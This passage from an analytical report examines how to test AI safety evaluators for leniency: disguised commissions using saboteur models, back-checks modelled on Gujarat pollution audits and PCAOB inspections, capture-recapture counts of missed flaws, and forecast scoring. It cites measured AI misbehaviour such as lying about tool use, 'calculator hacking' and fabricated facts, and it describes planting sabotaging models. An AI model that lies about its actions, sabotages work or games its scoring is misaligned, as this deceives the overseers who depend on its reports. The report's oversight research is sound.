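| Same gun | 267 | 0 | 119 | 386 |
| Different guns | 0 | 37 | 106 | 143 |

The examiners never gave a wrong answer, but many of their answers were inconclusive. They recognised 69% of the matching pairs and ruled out only 26% of the non-matching ones. The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence was poor, and some of the evidence was deliberately poor. That rule is reasonable for a damaged bullet, but it means the published record of no errors depends on how the laboratory scores inconclusive answers. Someone testing AI evaluators would also need to decide beforehand whether "we could not rule this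 out" counts as finding the fault, because an evaluator that writes it about every model will never be wrong.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of pairs, because several pairs can come from the same case. If each of the 51 cases counts as one trial, the true rate of cases with a wrong answer could still be nearly 6%.

### What a disguised commission would require

None of the AI experiments described here tested whether an outside evaluator would report unwelcome findings to a paying client. Liu and Yang came closest to a blind test, since they never told GPT-6 Astra that anyone had planted flaws, but Astra wasn't working for a client.

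A disguised commission would need the help of a real developer, because evaluators would be suspicious of an unknown company with a frontier model. Substituting a sabotaging model looks technically feasible. Treutlein and colleagues made their saboteur models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a developer could submit a model like that in place of the one it planned to release. The cover story would be harder to arrange. The model's documents would have to be consistent with its behaviour, and the few employees who dealt with the evaluator would have to keep the secret or not know it. The evaluator could agree in advance to occasional blind tests without knowing when they would come. Someone would also have to stop the evaluator from publishing a report on the fake model.

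The client would have to appear to want a good verdict, or the test would measure little beyond competence and effort. For example, a manager might mention an approaching launch date and a larger contract to follow. Developers shouldn't run such tests alone, since they benefit from lenient evaluators. It would be better for a government office that licenses auditors, like the one California's expert panel has proposed, to design the tests and keep the results.

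It might be easier to plant the fault in a written report. When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it examines an argument and the evidence behind it. A tester could add a failed safety test to the evidence, leave the report's reassuring conclusion unchanged, and see whether the reviewers objected.

An evaluator may fail a blind test because it is incompetent, careless or lenient. The tester can partly separate these explanations by giving the same evaluator similar faults in an open test. Suppose it reports 18 of 20 faults when it knows about the test and 10 of 20 when it doesn't. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, so the evaluator is probably trying less hard on ordinary work or holding back bad news. If each test had only ten faults and the evaluator reported nine and five, chance would produce such a gap about 14% of the time.

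At Houston's rate of one disguised commission in 20, an evaluator with 20 commissions a year would need 20 years to complete 20 disguised ones. But the tester could learn more from each one by also reading the evaluator's working notes, if the evaluator had agreed to that beforehand. If the notes describe the planted fault but the report omits it or plays it down, even that one case would be strong evidence that the evaluator had shaded its verdict, and a few would establish a habit.

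## What does checking an evaluator's work a second time reveal?

In a back-check, someone else re-examines a sample of the evaluator's real cases and compares the results, so it doesn't require the faulty system and convincing cover story that a disguised test does. The most careful study of back-checks comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors had the same conflict of interest that AI evaluators have when developers pay them.

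### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, takes readings and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, about half of which moved to a new system in 2009.

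Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. The auditors knew the chance of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

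The other factories went on hiring their own auditors, paying them about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a typical factory would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking them. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of these factories without warning the auditors.

| | Ordinary factories | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
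| Colleges' readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' "within the limit" readings over the colleges', all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

At the ordinary factories, the auditors reported 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories outside the new system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

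### The same auditors gave different reports

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new system than in their own reports on ordinary factories. An auditor who didn't know how to measure pollution would presumably have made the same mistakes everywhere, so the difference points to leniency or choosing not to do the work, rather than incompetence. It is much harder to separate these explanations using a record of defaults.

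An auditor's honest mistakes should make readings too high about as often as too low, but at ordinary factories the readings were too low on average and clustered just below the limit. Someone checking AI evaluators could look for the same two signs. Suppose a second examiner reassesses ten models and disagrees with the evaluator about all ten. If the evaluator and the examiner were equally likely to give the higher estimate of risk, the evaluator would give the lower one for nine or more models only about 1% of the time. Nine or more lower estimates would therefore show that the evaluator was lenient compared with the second examiner, though the second examiner might be too strict.

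### How much of the improvement came from back-checks?

The researchers made all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would give auditors only a weak reason to be honest, because factories would still want to hire auditors known to be lenient.

The researchers do have some evidence about the separate parts. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when pay began to depend on accuracy. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else may have changed then. There are also tentative signs that back-checks themselves improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at ordinary factories, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check those too.

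We therefore shouldn't expect back-checks alone to cut false AI assessments by 80%. But back-checks did detect the false reports at ordinary factories, where the researchers had changed nothing else.

A few back-checks a year might be enough to deter a lenient AI evaluator. Suppose an evaluator makes ten assessments a year, three of them lenient, and someone back-checks two at random. The chance of picking at least one lenient assessment is 53%. If the second examiner recognises leniency only half the time, the yearly chance of exposure is about 28%. In the repeated game described earlier, an evaluator had reason to be honest if that chance was above 2.2%, or above 22% if exposure would cost it only a tenth of its future income. A 28% chance is above both thresholds, but it is enough only if someone publishes the result and customers or regulators act on it.

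Rechecking an AI safety evaluation would be harder than the colleges' job, because they could measure the pollution again and nobody can measure a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. A second examiner could only repeat the tests behind the estimate, or read the evaluator's file and judge whether the evidence supports the verdict.

### Reading the accountants' files

Inspectors already read American accounting firms' files in this way. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year, and those with fewer at least every three years.

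The inspectors read parts of a firm's file, without redoing the audit, and ask whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The most serious kind of deficiency is when it did not have enough. For example, the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection: Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit in which Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices a company used to record some of its revenue.

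That doesn't mean the prices were wrong. Inspectors see only the firm's file and what the company has made public, and they can't question the company's managers or examine its books. Three of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2025 had serious deficiencies, but the inspection didn't show that any of Deloitte's opinions were incorrect. Similarly, an AI evaluator could call a risk very low on thin evidence and happen to be right.

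This kind of inspection works well for detecting leniency, because an inspector with the evaluator's file can compare the verdict with the evidence without knowing whether a catastrophe will ever happen. But the inspector can't see evidence that the evaluator never collected or has destroyed. If a Gujarat auditor had invented all his readings, his file could still have been consistent, and only a new measurement would have exposed him.

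Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
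| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and expected 39% for 2024.

The inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these figures don't show how common deficiencies are across all audits. At Deloitte in 2025, they chose 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose another four. All three deficient audits were among the 48. None of the 12 random audits had a serious deficiency, but that is consistent with a rate of up to 22%. The PCAOB also warns against comparing results across years or firms, because its inspectors look at different audits and different parts of them each time.

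Anyone back-checking AI evaluators would also have to choose between the most worrying cases and a random sample. Checking the most worrying cases finds more faults, but only a random sample can show how often an evaluator is lenient.

### Better audits or gentler inspectors?

The Big Four auditors' deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have lowered the rate only to between 14% and 17%. The article puts the probability that chance explains the whole fall at 1 in 14,000, a figure its author obtained from an AI model and then checked.

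The firms may really have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Ho and Flook add that preliminary findings in 2025 pointed to better audits, before the PCAOB's new chair took office in February 2026.

But the inspectors may have become more lenient. By then the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Accounting firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to challenge it, and the board can remove findings before publication. The board finished the four reports on dates up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings, but calls any explanation speculative because the law keeps the process confidential.

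The inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), so they were not lenient with everyone. They may still have been lenient towards the Big Four, which have far more political influence than a small brokerage's accountant.

The public therefore can't tell from a falling deficiency rate whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become more lenient, so it has the same trouble judging the inspectors as it had judging the auditors. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would help a great deal. The PCAOB can't publish the drafts, but according to the blog, the audit committees of the Big Four's clients can ask their auditors what changed. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing, from the start, how many findings it dropped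 after an evaluator objected, and why.

### A similar body for AI

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. They also call for standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditing and the AI industry. Auditors who followed best practice would get some legal protection, since a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. The nonprofit could help define best practice.

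Governments could also do the job themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine American auditing systems in high-risk industries, though they did not measure how well any of them worked. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. They recommend that government AI institutes run the most safety-critical tests of models and review other people's audits. They estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for its AI audits.

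An inspectorate also needs some power over the evaluators it catches. The July 2026 text of California's SB 813 listed five matters for a state commission to consider when deciding whether to suspend or end an AI auditor's registration, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection:

- failure to follow the appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in audit reports or required disclosures
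- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence

The final criteria may differ because lawmakers changed the bill before Newsom signed it in September. One change moved the framework to a different state agency.

All five concern the auditor's conduct and methods, not whether its verdicts turned out to be right. That makes sense for catastrophes, because one disaster is weak evidence about the evaluator who cleared the model. But the state would need another way to learn about poor conduct. Back-checks could provide evidence of misrepresentation, bad documentation or incompetence, yet the committee's account of the July bill includes no routine re-examination of auditors' work. Without it, California would probably depend on complaints and whistleblowers.

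Removal may not hurt much either, since California doesn't require frontier developers to use a registered auditor. A draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor. A federal centre would have reviewed the auditors' results and could have revoked their licences.

### When two parties examine the same AI model

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are already a kind of second check. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early warning threshold for the July models, both had seen much of the same evidence, so they disagreed about how to interpret it. Such a review is good at finding weak arguments but less good at finding missing evidence, because the reviewer starts from the developer's own account.

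Anthropic's proposed rules for AI, which the California committee quotes, would require an evaluator to publish its disagreements with a developer's key claims and to say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. These reviews would check the developer rather than the evaluator. To back-check METR, someone else would have to read the same confidential files and reach a verdict, ideally before seeing METR's.

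Rechecking old records can also reveal careless work. When Anthropic searched its past test runs in July 2026, it found break-ins that nobody had noticed for up to three months, although the evidence was in the logs.

Sometimes the second examiner tests the model from scratch. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Each found weaknesses in the other's models. A competitor has little reason to be lenient, though it may have reason to be harsh. That year, a US government team found two security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent after its release, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AISI also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

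A weakness found after release doesn't show that the earlier examiners were lenient. Whoever found it may have had more time, better tools or a lucky idea, and the developer may have changed the system in between. A fair back-check would give the second examiner the same version of the model and about the same time and access. Gujarat's colleges came close by measuring the same outlets within days of the first check. Frontier models change quickly, so developers would need to keep a copy of each version for the second examiner.

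Two evaluators may get different results because they ran different tests. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported a much higher rate of misbehaviour than Anthropic did, but the two had run different tests and counted different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap does not show that Anthropic was too lenient. To learn whether the government body or the developer was the better judge, someone would have to rerun one of the tests under the other's conditions.

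### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Comparing two examiners' lists of flaws can also give an estimate of how many both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

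Suppose one examiner finds 12 flaws in an AI model and another finds 10, and 6 of the flaws are on both lists. Together they have found 16. The second examiner found 6 of the first one's 12, which is half. If it found half of all the flaws, then its 10 findings imply a total of 20, and 4 flaws remain unseen. In general,

> estimated total = first examiner's findings × second examiner's findings / findings in common

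and here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The lists also give a rough measure of each examiner's sensitivity, without anyone having to plant flaws. The first examiner found 6 of the 10 flaws that the second found, so it probably finds about 60% of flaws.

These estimates are imprecise when the lists are short. With 5 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17. A 95% interval for this example would run from the 16 flaws already found to about 25.

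The method assumes that each examiner works independently and is equally likely to find any of the flaws. In practice, some flaws are obvious and others are hard for everybody. Suppose a model has 10 obvious flaws, each of which an examiner has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average:

| | Flaws | Found by each examiner | Found by both | Found by neither |
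|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Obscure | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| All | 30 | 11 | 8.3 | 16.3 |

The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15. The examiners have found about 14 between them, so they would conclude that only one flaw remained, when 16 do. Under the formula, a large overlap implies a thorough search, but these lists overlap so much because both examiners found the obvious flaws.

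If no current method could find the obscure flaws, none of them would appear on the lists. The model in the earlier example could have another 20 or 200 such flaws, and the estimate would still be 20.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. An examiner who specialises in cybersecurity and one who specialises in weapons will have few findings in common, even if each finds nearly everything in its own field. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two examiners rarely raise the same one. If 4 of the first examiner's 12 findings and 3 of the second's 10 were false alarms, with none in common, the lists would contain only 8 and 7 real flaws, and the estimate would fall from 20 to about 9. The estimate also depends on whether somebody counts "ignores limits on its permissions" and "uses tools without approval" as the same flaw.

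Even if the estimate of four unseen flaws is correct, it doesn't measure how serious they are. An evaluator could have found every trivial flaw and missed a serious one.

### Mistakes common to the whole field

Back-checks are best at catching an evaluator that left out a finding or skipped part of its work, because a competent second examiner will probably notice the gap. They are much worse at catching a mistake that every evaluator makes. S&P and Moody's usually agreed on their ratings of structured securities, but the ratings were still inflated. If AI evaluators all rely on tests that a model can recognise, a second set of clean results is also weak evidence that the model is safe.

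Adding examiners doesn't help with faults that no current method can find. Suppose these make up 15% of dangerous faults, and each examiner misses 6% of the rest. One examiner would miss about 20% of all dangerous faults. A second, working independently, would reduce the share missed to about 15.3%, but no number of examiners could reduce it below 15%.

A second check helps more if the second examiner works differently, for example by studying the model's internals when the first examiner only talked to it. But the comparison is then a poorer test of whether the first examiner was lenient, since an honest examiner may have missed a fault only because it lacked access to the internals. Planting faults in a model can reveal some blind spots that examiners share, because the tester knows about a fault even if every examiner misses it. This works only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought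 to plant.

Developers could also let examiners reassess old models with tools that didn't exist during the first assessment. If the examiners found a serious fault, they would have to determine whether the first evaluator could have known about it. They might be able to tell from the evaluator's working notes, if it had been required to keep them.

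## Can evaluators be scored on predictions that resolve sooner?

Planted faults and back-checks test what an evaluator can find in a system today. An evaluator could also make predictions that other people can check within months. Alongside a verdict such as "low", it might give a 20% chance that somebody will publish a working way around the model's biological-weapon safeguards by 31 March. It might also predict that the model will lie about its use of tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, or give a 70% chance that the developer's next model will solve a particular set of hacking problems.

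### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *o*:

> Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²
>
> Logarithmic score = −ln *p* if the event happens, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

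Lower is better for both. Suppose one evaluator gives a 20% chance that somebody will break the safeguard by 31 March, and another gives 60%:

| Forecast | Brier, if it breaks | Brier, if it holds | Logarithmic, if it breaks | Logarithmic, if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Both scores are "proper", meaning forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe. Suppose an evaluator believes a safeguard has a 60% chance of failing but says 20% to please the developer. Its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.40, instead of the 0.24 it would expect if it said 60%. Its expected logarithmic score is 1.05 instead of 0.67. The lenient forecast has a 40% chance of scoring better on any one question, because the safeguard may hold. But about eight such questions would on average give 20-to-1 evidence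 that 60% was the better forecast.

Scores on rare events barely distinguish one forecaster from another. If a year passes without a catastrophe, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and a forecast of 0.01% gets 0.00000001, a difference of about one millionth. Even after a catastrophe, the scores would be 0.998 and 0.9998, so the evaluator whose forecast was ten times lower would score only slightly worse. The logarithmic scores would be 6.9 and 9.2, a much clearer difference. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for rare events, although it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that happened. But in a year without a catastrophe, it separates the two forecasts by only 0.0009.

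Evaluators have to be tested on their predictions about common events. If an evaluator predicts one bad reply in 100,000 and the true rate is ten in 100,000, it takes about 21,000 replies on average to get 20-to-1 evidence against the prediction, and a popular chatbot produces that many within a minute.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI has tested such predictions on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader grades a sample of the new model's real conversations to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4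 from March 2026.

Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
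| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The median includes forecasts for older models that the researchers made in retrospect. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

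A fairer comparison is with a forecast of no change. The simulation scored better than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average logarithmic score was slightly worse. It did better when rates changed, and was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation also beat OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for being difficult. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a rate of disallowed content changed by at least that factor. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. An AI evaluator should have to beat the no-change forecast too, since anyone can get a respectable score by copying last month's figures.

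Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low and seven were too high, which could easily be chance. But all five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were too low. If an outside evaluator had made these forecasts, critics might well have called the evaluator lenient. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT, so a technical fault can produce the same pattern as leniency.

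The history of these forecasts also shows why somebody other than the forecaster should keep them. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, and its researchers filed a set on 6 March, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the results. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. The paper discloses all of this, but an evaluator that could lose its licence over a bad score might be less forthcoming.

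Even perfect scores would leave two problems. The same automated grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so if it misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate. The method also can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

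### Can outsiders make these forecasts?

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had OpenAI's models write new final replies to about 100,000 of them. The resulting predictions were surprisingly accurate for such old data. For the three most recent models in the study, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations.

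Evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader lost access to it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The forecasts were much worse for misbehaviour connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll say those errors were about 37 times as large as the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own averages, but larger errors make sense because WildChat contains mostly short chats. This is discouraging because the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents. OpenAI has had more success simulating its own employees' coding sessions, using their original code and records of past tool use. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

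An evaluator can therefore make a decent forecast about ordinary chats from public data, but only the developer can say what happened afterwards. A developer that disliked an evaluator could withhold the result or change how it graded the replies. Forecasts like these can be used to score evaluators only if developers publish the observed rates or let somebody else measure them.

### From 900 questions to 90,000

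Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict some of them. A model's answers vary, so one that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if asked 10,000 times. Each request therefore has some probability of getting a bad answer, even if nobody has seen one yet. The researchers measure these probabilities for a small set of requests and use the ten highest to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

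The prediction relies on a regularity in the most dangerous requests. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one gets a bad answer | Natural logarithm of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | −13.8 |
| 100 | 0.01% | −9.2 |
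| 1,000 | 0.2% | −6.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | −4.1 |
| 100,000 | 6.5% | −2.7 |

An evaluator that had tested only 100 requests would have the first two rows and could extrapolate the rest. It would predict that, among 100,000 requests, one would get a dangerous answer about once in 15 tries, although its own test had probably produced no dangerous answers.

Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by far more.

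A simpler method fits a bell-shaped curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the worst ones. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. An evaluator could choose the simpler method in good faith, or because it tends to underestimate risk. Scoring the evaluator's forecasts would expose the bias in either case.

The large sets came from the same source as the small ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when real attackers invent new kinds of request. It also covers increases of at most a thousandfold, while the most popular models answer billions of requests a day. Still, the forecasts are easy to check. An evaluator could publish a forecast for 100,000 requests, and anyone with access to the model and enough money could test it.

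### Does short-term accuracy carry over to catastrophes?

The best evidence comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants included experts on threats such as AI and pandemics, and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions, from the price of green hydrogen to the chance of human extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

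By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that all the correlations between people's scores on those questions and how worried they were about long-run catastrophes were close to zero.

Despite this disappointing result, short-term accuracy may still be a useful guide. Nobody knows the true risk of extinction, so the institute could compare accuracy only with people's beliefs about the risk, not with whether those beliefs were right. Many of the 38 questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or things that change slowly. Predicting no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. With that much luck in the scores, any real correlation will look smaller than it is.

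Questions closer to the danger may be more informative. Four of them asked about AI progress, and the table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
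| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios are likelihood ratios, and their logarithms are the differences between the two groups' logarithmic scores. If the four questions were independent, the combined evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to a single question, and the evidence is perhaps 4 to 1. This evidence is also only about how fast AI would become capable, and someone could predict that correctly but still be wrong about whether capable AI will kill people.

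An AI evaluator has a further reason to be accurate on one kind of question and not on another, because it knows which forecasts other people will score. It could predict every rate of misbehaviour honestly and still write 0.01% for the risk of catastrophe when it believed 0.1%. To make this harder, a regulator could require it to derive the verdict from predictions that include some checkable ones. Suppose an evaluator reaches 0.01% by multiplying three numbers:

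- a 10% chance that somebody breaks the model's biological safeguards within a year
- a 1% chance that, if so, a person who wants to kill many people uses the model to make a weapon
- a 10% chance that the weapon works

If people keep breaking the safeguards of the models an evaluator assesses within weeks, its 10% for safeguards should have been close to 100%, and its verdicts have been about ten times too low. The other two numbers still can't be checked, and a lenient evaluator could set those too low instead. But it would have to put them in writing, and other experts could then object to a particular number.

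The regulator should also choose the questions, since an evaluator could pick easy ones. The regulator should cancel any question whose conditions the developer changes, so that an evaluator doesn't lose points for a warning the developer acted on.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Researchers have proposed methods, called peer prediction, that compare forecasters with one another on numbers nobody can check. The simplest method pays two people more the closer their answers are to each other.

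In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, and people also earn points for predicting the others' answers well. Suppose a regulator asks 100 experts whether a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is above 0.1%. They all predict that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. Each "yes" scores ln(30/15), or 0.69, and each "no" scores ln(70/85), or −0.19. The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so an opinion that many hold privately will turn out to be more common than predicted. Unlike simply rewarding agreement, this method lets a minority answer score higher, as "yes" does here.

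But Prelec's proof that honest answers get the highest expected score assumes that everyone else is honest. Suppose 99 of the 100 experts say no, whatever they privately think, and all 100 predict that 2% will say yes. The one expert who honestly says yes then scores ln(1/2), or −0.69, while the others get about 0.01 each.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each forecaster for predicting the median answer of another group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, each person's best strategy is to do the same. But the researchers point out that other outcomes are equally stable. In their example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all predict the same number of future pandemic deaths. They might all do serious research and say 500 million, or all do none and say zero.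 In either case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone.

AI evaluators could get stuck in the same way. Suppose three of them all privately put a model's risk at 1 in 1,000, and each wins $10,000 if all three publish the same figure. One evaluator's choice looks like this:

| | Others publish 1 in 10,000 | Others publish 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | nothing |
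| It publishes 1 in 1,000 | nothing | $10,000 |

Evaluators earn the same reward from the prize for giving the lenient figure as for giving the honest one. If developers also prefer to hire lenient evaluators, all three will probably settle on 1 in 10,000 and get perfect scores.

As a remedy, Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster whom everyone knows to be diligent and honest, so that the others can win only by matching that person. In their experiment, a panel of 17 superforecasters filled this role. They asked 1,284 people to predict things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win money for predicting the outcomes, another for matching the panel, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the group matching the panel was as accurate as the group predicting outcomes, and both beat the third. On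 a second measure, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes.

But the superforecasters on the panel could win money only by predicting the real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people can be accurate by trying to match a panel that is itself scored against real outcomes. No such panel exists for AI catastrophes, and choosing an evaluator to match instead would require already knowing which evaluators aren't lenient.

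Honest forecasters can also agree and be wrong. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. If the 2022 tournament had paid superforecasters for predicting one another's answers about that milestone, a superforecaster who said 2.3% would have scored very well and one who said 50% badly.

Scoring evaluators on agreement also penalises an evaluator for knowing something that the others don't. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other team has probably found the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if only three other evaluators each have a 10% chance of seeing the same confidential file, the chance that none of them has seen it is 73%. An evaluator that finds evidence of serious danger in a developer's records would probably score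 better by leaving it out.

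## Would insurers' losses supply the missing record?

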